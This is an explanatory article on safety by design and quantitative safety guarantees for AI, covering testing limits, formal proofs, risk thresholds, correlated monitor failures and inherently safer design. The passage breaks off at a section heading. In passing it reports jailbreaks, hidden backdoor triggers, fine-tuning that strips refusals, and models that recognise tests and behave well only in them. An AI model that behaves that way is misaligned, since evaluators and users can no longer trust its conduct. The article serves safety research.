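# Safety by Design and Quantitative Safety Guarantees for AI Systems

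## Where the two ideas come from and what problem they answer

Safety by design and quantitative safety guarantees are two ideas for keeping artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing harm. Safety by design means choosing a system's training, architecture and code so that a hazard is absent or excluded, instead of guarding against it afterwards. For example, a toy that runs on a three-volt battery cannot electrocute a child, however badly it breaks. A quantitative safety guarantee is a justified upper bound on the probability of a defined harm, under stated assumptions. An example is a demonstration that a brake will fail at most once in ten million stops, provided that its owner services it every year.

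Engineers have long used both safety by design and quantitative safety guarantees. Their use in AI is recent and responds to the difficulty of knowing what a large model will do. Developers obtain the model's behaviour from data instead of writing it, and neither they nor an outside inspector can determine that behaviour by examining the finished model.

### How developers make a large model

A large model is a neural network, which consists of many layers of simple calculating units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength called a weight. At the start, the weights are arbitrary and the output is noise. During training, the network produces an output for an example, and an algorithm measures how far that output was from the desired one. The algorithm then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error.

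In pretraining, the first and usually the most computationally intensive stage, developers repeat this over an enormous amount of data. Language models train on text, much of it from the internet, and learn to predict the next piece. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with contributions from more than 100 experts, says that pretraining uses billions or trillions of examples and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months.

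The resulting base model can continue almost any text, but it does not yet behave like an assistant. Developers therefore train it further on examples of good answers and with reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm strengthens whatever led to a high score. The score may come from human raters' preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether code runs correctly. Developers alternate between this training and testing until they are satisfied with the results, then add software around the model, such as filters that block harmful requests.

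No one in this process writes the model's behaviour as rules that a machine executes. A bank's payment program refuses a withdrawal larger than the balance because a programmer wrote a line that compares the two numbers, and an auditor can find that line. When a language model declines to explain how to make a nerve agent, the refusal comes from the combined effect of billions of weights rather than from any such line. Training adjusted those weights until refusals became likely for requests like those in the training examples. Developers find out by testing how far the tendency extends to other kinds of request. Several companies publish documents on how their models should behave and use them to guide training and testing, but the behaviour the weights produce may differ from what the documents describe.

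Developers accept this because nobody knows how to write the rules by hand for most of what these models do. *The Singapore Consensus* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference of AI scientists and policymakers, gives the example of a physicist. She could typically program a rocket-steering algorithm that she had worked out herself, but not the image processing she uses to recognise her mother.

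### What tests of a finished model show

Because a model has no rules that developers can read, they judge it by its behaviour. They run evaluations, which are standard sets of tasks that measure an ability or how often a fault occurs, and red-teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to provoke harmful behaviour. Companies use the results in their safety plans, which twelve companies published or updated in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. Many of these plans rely on a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that triggers extra safeguards. For example, if tests suggest that a model could substantially help a novice make a biological weapon, the company tightens security and monitoring. Such a threshold describes what a model can do and does not give the probability that anyone will be harmed.

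Testing of this kind finds real faults, and developers repair many of them, but a test that finds no faults doesn't show that none remain. Tegmark and colleagues mention a system that consistently gave bomb-making instructions to users who asked in Morse code, a fault discovered only after release. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of ChatGPT, which evaluators had examined for several months before users found ways round its precautions within a day of its release. The paper adds that, in the extreme case, someone could hide a trigger in a model so well that finding it without already knowing it would be about as hard as breaking a cipher.

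Testers miss things because they can try only a tiny fraction of a model's possible inputs. If a model reads text in pieces from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 100,000²⁰, or 10¹⁰⁰, possible inputs only twenty pieces long. Testers can use statistics to draw conclusions from a sample, but only about inputs that resemble the sample, and an attacker looks for inputs that do not.

Bengio and colleagues therefore warn that a red team's failure to find risks does not show that the risks are low. The outcome depends on who is on the team, what instructions they receive, how many rounds of attack they make and which tools the model can use. Some researchers doubt that the results are reproducible. Bengio and colleagues call the underlying problem an "evaluation gap", meaning that performance in tests before release does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world. Test questions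 sometimes appear in the training data, which inflates scores. Models also distinguish tests from real use more often than they used to, so they may behave well in tests but not after release.

### Specification, verification and proof

People who build safety-critical software meet the same limit of testing, and some of them respond with mathematical proof. A proof needs a specification, a precise statement of which behaviours or outcomes are acceptable. Verification is the work of checking whether a system meets its specification. Tegmark and colleagues distinguish it from validation, the work of checking that the specification and the finished system serve the people who need them. An engineer can succeed at one and fail at the other, as a very small program shows. Suppose that the controller of a boiler receives a requested water temperature in whole degrees Celsius and passes it on as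 follows:

    if request > 60: output 60
    otherwise:       output request

The specification requires the output never to exceed 60, because hotter water scalds. A tester might try requests of 20, 59, 60, 61 and 5,000 and get five correct results. The tester would get the same results even if somebody had secretly added a line that outputs 95 for a request of exactly 4,217.

A proof closes that gap by covering every whole number, including those nobody would think to try. If the request is above 60, the output is 60, which meets the specification. Otherwise, the output equals the request, which is at most 60. For the altered program, the proof fails at the added line. Formal verification means using a mathematical proof like this one to show that a system meets a specification in every case its assumptions cover.

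The proof holds only under its assumptions, one of which is that the request is a whole number. Many programming languages also have a special value meaning "not a number", which can result from dividing zero by zero. The test "is it greater than 60?" is false for this value, so the program would send it to the boiler. The proof also doesn't cover whether the boiler heats the water to the temperature it receives. The specification allows an output of minus 40, so a fully verified controller could still let the pipes freeze. Proving that the program meets its specification would not reveal this last fault, because it is a failure of validation.

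A neural network is also a program, and its arithmetic is as definite as the boiler controller's, so nothing in principle rules out proofs about it. Such proofs are harder for a large model because no single line of its code corresponds to the rule that matters, as one does in the boiler controller. The rule itself is also harder to state, since "does not help anyone to commit a crime" is not a formula like "at most 60". Dalrymple and colleagues concede that harm and causation are hard to formalise in general, though they cite theoretical proposals for both.

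### The comparison with bridges, aircraft and reactors

Proponents of guarantees compare AI today to earlier stages of other dangerous technologies. Dalrymple and colleagues observe that aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices must pass exceptionally rigorous certification. They argue that AI systems of comparable danger should meet standards at least as strict, and that developers should have to demonstrate that their systems do so. As a historical example, they write that about 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a deeper theoretical understanding of civil engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

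At face value that is a more than sixtyfold improvement, but the two figures are only roughly comparable. They come from separate works, McCullough (2001) and Cook (2014), and may not measure the same thing, since one is a share of newly built bridges and the other is a rate for bridges in general. Materials, inspection and building codes also changed over the period, so better theory probably does not explain all of the improvement. Still, a society can insist on a stated failure rate only once engineers know how to calculate or measure one.

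The comparison is weaker on the theory and data available to engineers. A structural engineer can calculate the stress in a girder from its dimensions and load, and can consult a long record of collapses. Designers of aircraft and reactors know the physics of a turbine blade or a coolant pump and have data on how often such parts fail. Nobody has a comparable theory that predicts a large model's behaviour from its weights. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a rigorous account of how networks generalise beyond their training data as something researchers are still working towards. The record of AI failures is short, and each new model makes part of it obsolete. Tegmark and colleagues find that current measurements generally lack standardisation, repeatability and precision. Some users also look for inputs that will make an AI system fail, a problem that traffic does not pose for a bridge.

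So the comparison with bridges is a good reason to want stated failure rates for dangerous AI systems, but a much weaker reason to expect the necessary theory to arrive in time. Bridge builders could also learn from collapses that did only local damage, while the proponents are partly worried that some failures of advanced AI would do wider damage.

### How the two ideas became one research direction

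Dalrymple and colleagues concluded from this comparison that if testing a finished model cannot yield a strong guarantee, developers should build systems for which one can be obtained. The design is then largely a means to make a quantitative guarantee possible. They called approaches that combine a mathematical model of the system's surroundings, a specification and a verifier "guaranteed safe AI", and they named seven research agendas, the earliest from 2020, as central examples.

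The pairing soon spread. Tegmark and colleagues included a section called "Guaranteed safety by design" in their priorities, covering research that aims at systems guaranteed to meet their specification, or to meet it with a guaranteed probability. Examples include translating part of what a network has learned into formally verified code, or assembling a system from smaller verified components. Elsewhere they described formal verification as a "100% guarantee given specified assumptions", and suggested that quantitative bounds on risk could one day provide assurances like those for jet engines and nuclear reactors. They also admitted that current methods cannot give strong assurance about the behaviour of frontier systems, the most capable models of the day.

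More than 100 people from 11 countries took part in that conference, which shows that the idea had become respectable. But the conference is not independent confirmation of the idea, because Max Tegmark, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell sat on its planning committee and had written the 2024 proposal with Dalrymple and colleagues.

When researchers met again in Singapore in May 2026, they promised less than they had a year earlier. They dropped the heading about guaranteed safety by design and moved what was left of its content into a short passage on quantitative verification. They now described systems that are safe by design in some ways, left out the 100% guarantee, and judged the methods neither common nor practical for frontier systems. They also wrote of bounds on the likelihood of certain behaviours instead of bounds on risk. This is a weaker claim, because limiting how often a model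 produces some output does not by itself limit how often people are harmed. An overview still mentioned systems guaranteed to meet their specifications, and the researchers kept the references to jet engines and reactors and, almost word for word, the admission about frontier systems.

Bengio and colleagues, who write for policymakers, are similarly cautious about current techniques, which they conclude can reduce failure rates but not to the level that many high-stakes settings require. Setting an acceptable level of risk remains difficult, and there is no established mechanism for checking a developer's decision to accept a risk before release. They recommend that risk managers consider "defence-in-depth", which means using several independent layers of safeguards so that others still hold if one fails.

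Layered safeguards can yield a combined failure rate, but only if their failures are independent, as Dalrymple and colleagues explain. If each of two independent safeguards fails at most once in *n* cases, both fail together at most once in *n*² cases. Two such filters that each miss one malicious request in a hundred would both miss only one in ten thousand. If the same trick defeats both filters, however, the joint rate stays at one in a hundred. Filters trained on similar data may well miss the same requests, so anyone who multiplies the rates needs evidence that the failures are independent.

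### A safer design and a number are separate achievements

Either idea can exist without the other, although proponents have tied them together. AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, is extremely capable in that one domain, but it lacks the autonomy to pursue tasks by itself and the generality to take on different ones. Tegmark and colleagues class it as easy to control for that reason. Its narrowness prevents it from talking a user into a fraud, and this is clear without calculating a probability. Nobody has quantified the chance that somebody misuses its predictions.

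Safety can be measured numerically even in a system whose makers gave it no special place in the design. In the simplest quantitative assessment that Dalrymple and colleagues describe, a company drives an autonomous car for a million miles, counts the failures and infers a failure rate, whatever software the car runs. They also note that this rate may no longer hold if human drivers get used to autonomous cars and become more aggressive around them, even though the car itself hasn't changed.

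## What a quantitative safety guarantee states, and the threshold it must meet

A million miles of test driving give a failure rate for one car on the roads where it drove. That rate becomes a guarantee only when someone specifies what counts as a failure, where and for how long the rate applies, and what conditions must stay true for it to hold.

### The parts of a guarantee

Suppose a company wants an AI agent, a model that can take actions such as sending messages or moving money, to pay its suppliers. The developer guarantees that over the next twelve months, while the agent handles at most a million invoices, the probability that it sends any payment to an account outside the approved list is at most 1 in 1,000. The developer has 95% confidence in this figure. The guarantee applies only if the list is correct, the invoices resemble last year's, and nobody alters the agent's software.

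The harmful event here is a payment to an unapproved account. An auditor can find such a payment in the bank records, whereas two auditors might disagree about whether the agent had caused "financial harm". However, under this narrow definition the agent could pay an approved supplier twice without breaking the guarantee. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes a similar choice for larger harms. A regulator can limit the probability of deaths, or of an event that may lead to deaths, such as a terrorist group acquiring a biological weapon. The probability of such an event is usually easier to estimate than the probability of deaths, but it is harder to decide what probability to accept.

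A probability also needs a source of uncertainty. For the payment agent, this is mainly which invoices arrive. It could also be the random choices by which a language model picks its words, a hardware fault or an expert's own uncertainty. If a developer assumes that invoices will resemble last year's, the resulting figure does not apply to a fraudster who writes invoices to mislead the agent. The certificate for neural networks that Levy and Perl (2026) propose in *Bounding the Black Box* has the same limit. It concerns the probability that a random disturbance of the input, such as glare on a camera, makes the network give a wrong answer. They exclude deliberate attacks, so even an excellent certificate would not show that the system could withstand one.

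The number of failures that a given failure rate implies depends on the period and scope of use. A popular agent might take a billion actions a year, so a failure rate of one in a million per action would mean about 1,000 failures a year (10⁹ × 10⁻⁶). A rate of one in 10¹¹ per action (0.01 ÷ 10⁹), which is 100,000 times stricter, would keep the probability of even one failure in the year to at most 1%. This holds whether or not the failures are independent, because the probability of at least one failure is never more than the sum of the probabilities for the separate actions.

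### From proof to estimate

The strength of the example's 1 in 1,000 bound depends on how the developer obtained it. People use the word "guarantee" for several kinds of claim, some of which can be wrong even when all their assumptions are right.

A worst-case proof covers every case that its assumptions allow and needs no probabilities. For example, a proof that a boiler controller never requests water above 60 degrees holds even if an attacker chooses the inputs.

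A sound probabilistic bound allows for failures but limits how likely they are. If a chip maker's figures for random memory errors are correct, an engineer can bound the probability that an account number changes by adding up the probabilities of all the errors that would change it. The total may be higher than the true probability, since it double-counts cases where two errors occur together, but it cannot be lower.

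A statistical confidence bound comes from a sample, so bad luck can make it too low. If testers of the payment agent happen to draw unusually easy invoices, they will find too few failures. A confidence level of 95% means their method would give too low a bound in at most 5% of repeated tests. It does not mean that this agent has a 95% probability of being safe.

Other methods converge to a correct bound only as computing time grows without limit. For example, a program might search for the invoices most likely to fool the agent, improving its estimate the longer it runs. If the developer stops it after a week, the estimate may still be too low, unless a separate proof limits the remaining error. Dalrymple and colleagues accept such results as guarantees, particularly where no proof is available. This is generous, because every real decision has to rely on a computation that was stopped after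 a finite time.

An estimate without a proof, whether it comes from expert judgement, a simulation or extending a trend, is not a guarantee, because the true probability could be higher. Adding "at most" to the estimate does not change this. The estimate may still be close to the truth, and it may be the best information available.

### When safeguards fail together

Developers often combine safeguards to reach a low probability of failure. Two monitors that each miss 1 in 100 of the agent's bad payments would jointly miss 1 in 10,000 if their misses were independent. But if a tenth of each monitor's misses have a shared cause, perhaps because the developer trained both on a set of frauds that lacks one common type, that cause alone makes both monitors miss 1 bad payment in 1,000. Engineers call this common-cause failure. The other misses, 9 in 1,000 for each monitor, coincide with probability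 0.009², or about 0.00008, if they are independent. The joint rate is therefore about 0.00108, or roughly 1 in 1,000, which is more than ten times the rate for independent monitors.

Adding monitors does not help against a weakness they all share. Three independent monitors would together miss one bad payment in a million, but three with the same gap in their training would still miss about one in 1,000. Halving the misses each monitor makes independently would barely change that rate. The developer would do better to find and remove the shared cause, but this is hard for neural networks because nobody can list all the weaknesses two of them might share.

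Aircraft designers must address this problem explicitly. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) advises in *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), a circular on system safety, that no single failure should prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely. Designers should also assume that further failures will follow during the same flight, unless they can show that the combination is extremely improbable. The designer therefore has to establish independence, and the developer of a monitored AI agent could reasonably face the same demand.

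### Doubt about the assumptions

Every kind of guarantee depends on assumptions, and these may be false. Let H be the harm and A the event that all the assumptions hold. The harm can occur either when they hold or when they fail, so its total probability is

P(H) = P(H | A) × P(A) + P(H | not A) × P(not A).

Here P(H | A) means the probability of harm if the assumptions hold. Neither P(A) nor P(H | not A) can exceed 1, and replacing both with 1 can only raise the right-hand side. This gives

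P(H) ≤ P(H | A) + P(not A).

The probability of harm is at most the proven bound plus the probability that the proof's assumptions fail. If a developer proves a bound of 10⁻⁹ but sees a 1% chance that the assumptions fail, the overall bound is about 1%, ten million times weaker than the proven one. Proving a bound of 10⁻¹² instead would make no practical difference.

The true probability of harm may be well below 1%, because false assumptions do not always lead to harm. But to claim a lower figure, the developer must also defend a limit on P(H | not A), the probability of harm when the assumptions fail. If that limit is 1 in 1,000, the overall bound falls to about 1 in 100,000, which is still ten thousand times the figure in the proof.

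The equation comes from *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008), a study of catastrophes such as asteroid impacts and the feared effects of particle colliders. In its example, a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader who thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, should put the probability at just over one in a million.

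Errors in other fields give some evidence of how often careful arguments fail. Journals had retracted about 6 in 100,000 biomedical papers, but according to a statistical model, the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff, who have strong reasons to be careful, got the dose wrong about 1–2% of the time. A fault in a search routine in Java's standard library went unnoticed for nine years because it appeared only with very large lists. None of these examples applies directly to a proof about an AI system, but together they make it hard to justify putting the chance that such a proof is flawed as low as one in a million.

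Ord and colleagues agree that a flaw in an argument can generally mean the risk is lower than stated as well as higher. But when the stated risk is one in a billion, almost any other value is higher, so doubt about the argument raises the estimate. They respond to the complaint that doubt can never be removed entirely by noting that a second, independent argument for the same conclusion reduces it. Independence matters here, as it does with monitors, because two proofs that use the same description of the world will both fail if that description is wrong.

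Ord and colleagues distinguish doubt about the background theory, doubt about the model that applies it to a particular case, and doubt about the calculation. A computer can check the steps of a formal proof, which removes most of the doubt about the calculation. The check does not show that the model includes everything that could cause harm, and this is likely to be the largest doubt for an AI system that acts among people.

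### Four tests of a meaningful guarantee

A guarantee must meet four conditions to support a decision about safety. The harmful event must be defined clearly enough that people can agree afterwards on whether it happened. Whoever states the probability must be able to explain what is uncertain, and either why the method cannot understate the risk or how often it might. Outsiders must be able to check the assumptions, before the system is used where possible and otherwise while it is running. The upper bound on the probability, after allowing for doubt about the assumptions, must be below the risk threshold, which is the highest probability of that harm that someone with the authority to decide has accepted in advance.

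The payment agent's guarantee passes one test because it covers a defined event. Its assumptions might fail another, because nobody can check beforehand that next year's invoices will resemble last year's, though the company could watch for changes and stop the agent. Whether 1 in 1,000 is low enough depends on the company. A firm that could recover a stray payment might accept it, but a central bank probably would not. A vacuous bound, such as a proof that the probability is at most 100%, passes the other tests but is too high.

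### How older industries set their thresholds

Regulators of dangerous industries have set risk thresholds for decades. Koessler and colleagues collected limits from several of them, including these:

| Field | Harm | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation | A failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion per flight hour |
| UK nuclear power | Death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year, broadly acceptable below 1 in a million |
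| UK transport of dangerous substances | An accident that kills 1,000 people | Unacceptable at 1 in 10,000 per year, acceptable at 1 in a million |
| Swiss fixed installations and tunnels | An accident that kills 1,000 people | Unacceptable at 1 in a billion per year, acceptable at 1 in 100 billion |

The International Federation of Airworthiness explains how the aviation figure is derived. The aim is less than one accident per 10 million hours from all of an aircraft's systems together, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. If a typical large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, each may account for at most a hundredth of that total, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. One aircraft would have to fly continuously for more than 114,000 years to accumulate a billion hours, so no manufacturer can demonstrate this rate by flying the finished aircraft. Manufacturers must instead calculate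 it from the failure rates of parts and how those failures combine. The current circular, FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, has a separate section on justifying the assumptions and data behind such calculations.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set its safety limits relative to the risks that people already face. For a person living near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents. A similar 0.1% limit applies to cancer deaths in the surrounding population. *Nuclear Reactor Risk Assessment*, an introductory account, gives a rate of 50 accidental deaths per 100,000 people per year, which would put the limit on prompt deaths at about one in two million per year.

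These figures guide decisions but do not bind operators. The policy statement containing them was not a regulation, and in a later decision the NRC insisted that they were "goals" and not limits. Engineers also use simpler goals derived from them, such as keeping the frequency of reactor core damage below 1 in 10,000 per year. An advisory committee wanted to make core damage a fundamental goal. The case against, set out in an NRC paper (2000), was that the commission's mission is to protect the public and the environment, while the reactor's own safety is the operator's responsibility. Core damage frequency is useful because engineers can calculate it more easily than deaths and have models that connect the two.

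A safety threshold needs more than one number when accidents vary in size. Regulators often use an F/N curve, which plots the permitted frequency F of accidents against the number of deaths N. The permitted frequency falls as the number of deaths rises. If a regulator allowed the same average number of deaths per year from accidents of each size, an accident that killed 1,000 people would have to be 100 times rarer than one that killed 10. A regulator who regards a large disaster as worse than the same number of deaths spread over many accidents would make the curve steeper. Dalrymple and colleagues want specifications for AI to include criteria of this kind, ideally after collective deliberation.

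Experienced regulators can set very different limits. The British and Swiss limits in the table both concern accidents that kill 1,000 people, yet they differ by a factor of 100,000. Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators had copied limits from other industries or countries. Some had looked at the risks people accept in everyday activities such as driving, and few had systematically compared costs and benefits. Many regulators use two limits, as in British nuclear power. Risk above the upper limit is unacceptable. Between the two, an operator must keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost far more than they are worth.

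The range of hazards a threshold covers also matters, because a company that may split a risk into categories, each with its own generous limit, can make a dangerous total look acceptable. US rocket regulators once set separate limits of 30 in a million each for flying debris, toxic release and blast. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, close to the earlier total of 90 in a million.

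### Capability thresholds and proposals for AI

AI developers have mostly used capability thresholds instead. Anthropic's 2023 policy, which Dalrymple and colleagues describe, sorted models into safety levels. A model reached the third level if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with tools such as search engines and textbooks, or if it showed a low level of autonomous ability. Koessler and colleagues point out that the "risk thresholds" in OpenAI's policy of the same year were also capability thresholds, because OpenAI defined them by what a model could do and gave no likelihood or severity of harm.

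A company often cannot be certain whether a model has crossed such a threshold. In 2025 Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each warned that their tests could not rule out dangerous biological, chemical or cyber abilities in some models. A company that adds safeguards in response is being cautious, but it has not estimated how likely harm is with or without them. The risk also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, what access they have to it and how strong society's defences are, and testing the model does not measure any of these.

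Koessler and colleagues propose using both risk thresholds and capability thresholds. A company or, preferably, a regulator would first decide how much risk to accept. Analysts would then trace how a model's capabilities could lead to harm and work out the capability level at which the risk would become too high without extra safeguards. That level would become the capability threshold, and the company can test whether a model has reached it far more reliably than it can estimate risk. Nuclear safety uses core damage in a similar way, but nuclear engineers have detailed models connecting core damage to deaths, while AI researchers are only beginning to build the equivalent.

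In their view, a risk threshold has several advantages over a capability threshold alone. It concerns the harm that society cares about, and regulators can apply the same unit, such as expected deaths, to cyberattacks and biological weapons. A company sets the threshold beforehand, so it cannot look at an estimate and then decide that the risk is acceptable. A developer also remains free to find cheaper or better safeguards. They nevertheless conclude that current estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to determine decisions on their own and, for now, should only inform them.

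Regulators would also have to choose a baseline. For a risk that already exists, such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues prefer to limit the absolute increase that a model causes. The same percentage rise means many more deaths for a common cause, like heart attacks, than for a rare one, like shark attacks. But if the baseline includes competitors' models, every company can argue that its own model adds little, and the total risk can rise without any company crossing its threshold.

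SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, has tried to produce the estimates that such thresholds need. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out a procedure in six steps:

1. Choose representative scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a target and a method.
2. Break each scenario into quantities that somebody can estimate.
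3. Estimate the risk without AI.
4. Choose indicators of AI ability, such as scores on standard tests.
5. Ask experts how a given score would change each quantity.
6. Combine the answers in a large number of random simulations, which give a range of outcomes instead of a single figure.

The core calculation in each scenario multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 groups each make 20 attempts per year, 5% of attempts succeed and each success costs its victim $200,000. The expected damage is $20 million per year. If AI raised each of the four quantities by only half, the damage would rise about fivefold, to $101 million.

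A guarantee concerns the probability of a bad outcome, and expected damage, which is an average, puts a limit on that probability. By Markov's inequality, the probability that damage reaches a given amount is at most the expected damage divided by that amount. If expected damage is $20 million a year, the probability of losing $2 billion or more in a year is at most 1%. If experts have guessed the expected damage too low, this bound will be too low as well.

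Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the procedure to nine kinds of cyberattack. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they invited agreed to estimate the quantities for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. For the other scenarios, they asked a language model to play five different experts. On the ransomware scenario, where they could compare the two, the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were much larger than the language model's, in places more than ten times as large. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

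Levy and Perl instead propose that a public authority set the acceptable failure probability and the conditions the system must handle. A statistical test would then determine whether the system passes. They compare the authority's decision to setting a speed limit, where society accepts some accidents in return for mobility. Their example, an automatic braking system, uses aviation's failure limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour and divides it among glare, a scratched lens and sensor noise. The example is a proof of concept, and no real car has received such a certificate. Their suggested formula for planning the test would require more than 10¹⁸ samples to demonstrate a rate that low with 99% confidence.

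The law does not yet set such thresholds. The EU's AI Act requires the remaining risk of a high-risk system to be acceptable but, as Levy and Perl complain, does not define "acceptable" numerically. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Under the code, developers should define tiers of risk by a model's capabilities, may add estimates of risk, and should explain why they consider the remaining risk acceptable. Each developer proposes its own acceptable level.

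### The charge of false precision

Many people regard numerical estimates for unprecedented harms as guesswork. There are no past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a frequency, experts may overlook whole routes to disaster, and nobody fully understands why the systems fail. Koessler and colleagues add that thresholds give companies a reason to produce low estimates. A company could choose convenient values from a wide defensible range and make the result look rigorous. To make this harder, Koessler and colleagues suggest that different outside assessors estimate different steps towards a harm, so that none controls the final figure.

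Defenders of quantification reply that decisions about risk cannot wait for good data. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI to the launch of the space shuttle Challenger, whose engineers warned of disaster without data from large statistical trials. Risk managers often have to use imprecise and contested probabilities based on expert judgement, and a company that releases a model without estimating the risk has still accepted some level of it. This is a good argument for using rough estimates, but not for treating them as bounds on the risk.

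A more ambitious reply is that numbers make assumptions easier to examine. Two experts who both call a risk "significant" may not notice that one expects twice as many attackers and the other ten times as many. Giving the figures lets them discuss why they differ. In the cyber study, for example, current AI appeared to reduce the risk in two of the nine scenarios. A verbal assessment would probably have hidden the error behind this odd result, but Murray and colleagues had separate figures for each step and could trace part of the result to the language model's estimates. Their ranges were narrower and more symmetrical than those in the baseline, which lowered the average.

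People can also discover that a numerical estimate is wrong. Murray and colleagues imagine a forecast that AI will multiply cybercrime damages by ten. If the yearly figures show no effect, reviewers can reject the forecast. This works for cybercrime, which happens constantly, but much less well for catastrophes. If someone estimates a 1% risk of catastrophe per year, ten years without one don't refute the estimate, because it implies about a 90% chance of that outcome. For the harms that worry people most, reviewers can examine the reasoning behind an estimate but can hardly ever check the result against experience.

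In a 2025 paper on weakened AI risk thresholds, Heidy Khlaaf, a specialist in the safety of critical systems, and Sarah Myers West argue that AI companies and AI safety organisations have replaced established safety methods with vaguer ones of their own. In Khlaaf's view, this has lowered the standard for nuclear and defence systems and taken decisions about acceptable harm away from democratic institutions. She wants AI systems in those settings to meet the existing thresholds.

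Her criticism applies even if nobody can yet calculate AI risks accurately. In aviation, a designer who cannot show that a combination of failures is extremely improbable has to design the aircraft to withstand it. By the same rule, an AI developer who cannot estimate a risk would have to restrict or redesign the system, and could not use the missing estimate to justify a looser threshold. The rule would be burdensome for general-purpose models, whose uses nobody can list in advance, and it would prevent some harmless uses along with the dangerous ones.

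## What safety by design means, and how it is pursued in training

A developer who redesigns a system because nobody can estimate its risk needs a way to distinguish a safer design from the old design with added safeguards. Chemical engineers have made that distinction since the 1970s. A 1974 explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England, prompted Trevor Kletz of the British company ICI to give a 1978 lecture titled "What You Don't Have Can't Leak". According to the American Institute of Chemical Engineers article *Apply Inherently Safer Design Concepts to Existing Facilities*, the lecture was the first clear discussion of inherently safer chemical plants.

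### Inherently safer design

For these engineers, a hazard is a property of a material or of the conditions of its use, so removing the hazard requires changing the material or the conditions. *Inherently Safer Design* (Hendershot, 2004) describes four ways to do this. A company can keep less of the dangerous substance, as one European manufacturer did when it built equipment to make phosgene, a toxic gas, on demand instead of storing many tons of it. It can substitute something milder, such as a solid disinfectant for chlorine gas at a swimming pool. It can use the substance in a less dangerous form, as Alfred Nobel did when he absorbed nitroglycerine in an inert carrier to make dynamite. Finally, it can simplify the controls so that operators make fewer mistakes.

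Hendershot stresses that a design is inherently safer only with respect to a particular hazard. Water-based paint does not catch fire as solvent-based paint does, but microbes can grow in it because it is less toxic, so the manufacturer has to add a biocide, which Hendershot classes as an "add-on". Chlorofluorocarbons replaced refrigerants that were poisonous or flammable, but decades later scientists discovered that chlorofluorocarbons harmed the environment.

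*Principles of engineering safety* (Möller and Hansson, 2008) sorts 24 principles for making systems safer, drawn from the engineering literature, into four categories: inherently safe design, safety reserves, safe fail and procedural safeguards. In inherently safe design, hazards are "excluded rather than just enclosed" (Hansson, 2006, *Safe Design*). Safety reserves are spare strength, as when an engineer designs a bridge for twice the greatest load it will carry. A system with safe fail stays safe when it breaks down. For example, a train stops if the driver lets go of the handle. Procedural safeguards include audits, training and warning signs.

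Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, looked for a machine learning counterpart to each category. Developers can build in a safety reserve by training a model for the worst plausible mismatch between its training data and the cases it will be used on. They can make it fail safely by letting it decline to answer and pass the case to a person. Publishing code and data for audit is a procedural safeguard. For inherently safe design, he proposed using models simple enough for people to read and excluding inputs that have no causal connection to the outcome. For example, a model that predicts illness partly from the brand of the hospital's scanner could fail when the hospital switches brands.

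A later paper, *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (2016), adds that interpreting and repairing a complex model after training does not count as inherently safe design, because the interpretation is not the rule that the model uses to make predictions. By this standard, no large language model has an inherently safe design. Developers can still apply the broader idea by excluding hazards from what such a model learns.

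### A test for AI systems

One way to apply safety by design is to imagine removing every add-on safeguard, meaning anything that restrains a hazard already present in the system, and ask whether the safety property remains. This matters in practice for open-weight models because anyone can download and alter their weights, and some users will remove whatever safeguards they can.

An output filter, a program that blocks dangerous answers before they reach the user, does not make a model safe by design, because anyone who runs the model without the filter gets those answers.

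A refusal learned late in training is a harder case because it is part of the weights and cannot simply be switched off, but users can train it away. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep Ignorance* that a few hundred steps or fewer of fine-tuning (a short further round of training) can consistently undo existing safeguards of this kind. That so little training recovers a dangerous ability suggests the late training only suppressed it. A learned refusal is therefore an add-on too. Researchers can also turn the test into a measurement by comparing how much training it takes to bring out the dangerous ability with how much a model that never had the ability needs to learn it.

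If developers never train a model on the dangerous material, the model passes because it has no safeguard to remove. Someone can still add the material later, through further training or by pasting it into a prompt, so developers have to deal with that possibility separately.

A model that never saw the dangerous material might still be able to work it out from ordinary chemistry. Such a model is safe by design against reciting a known recipe, but not against helping someone make a weapon, because it could still do that with every safeguard removed. The developer must therefore say which hazard a design excludes, and may have to withdraw the claim for a more capable model trained on the same data.

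### Filtering the pretraining data

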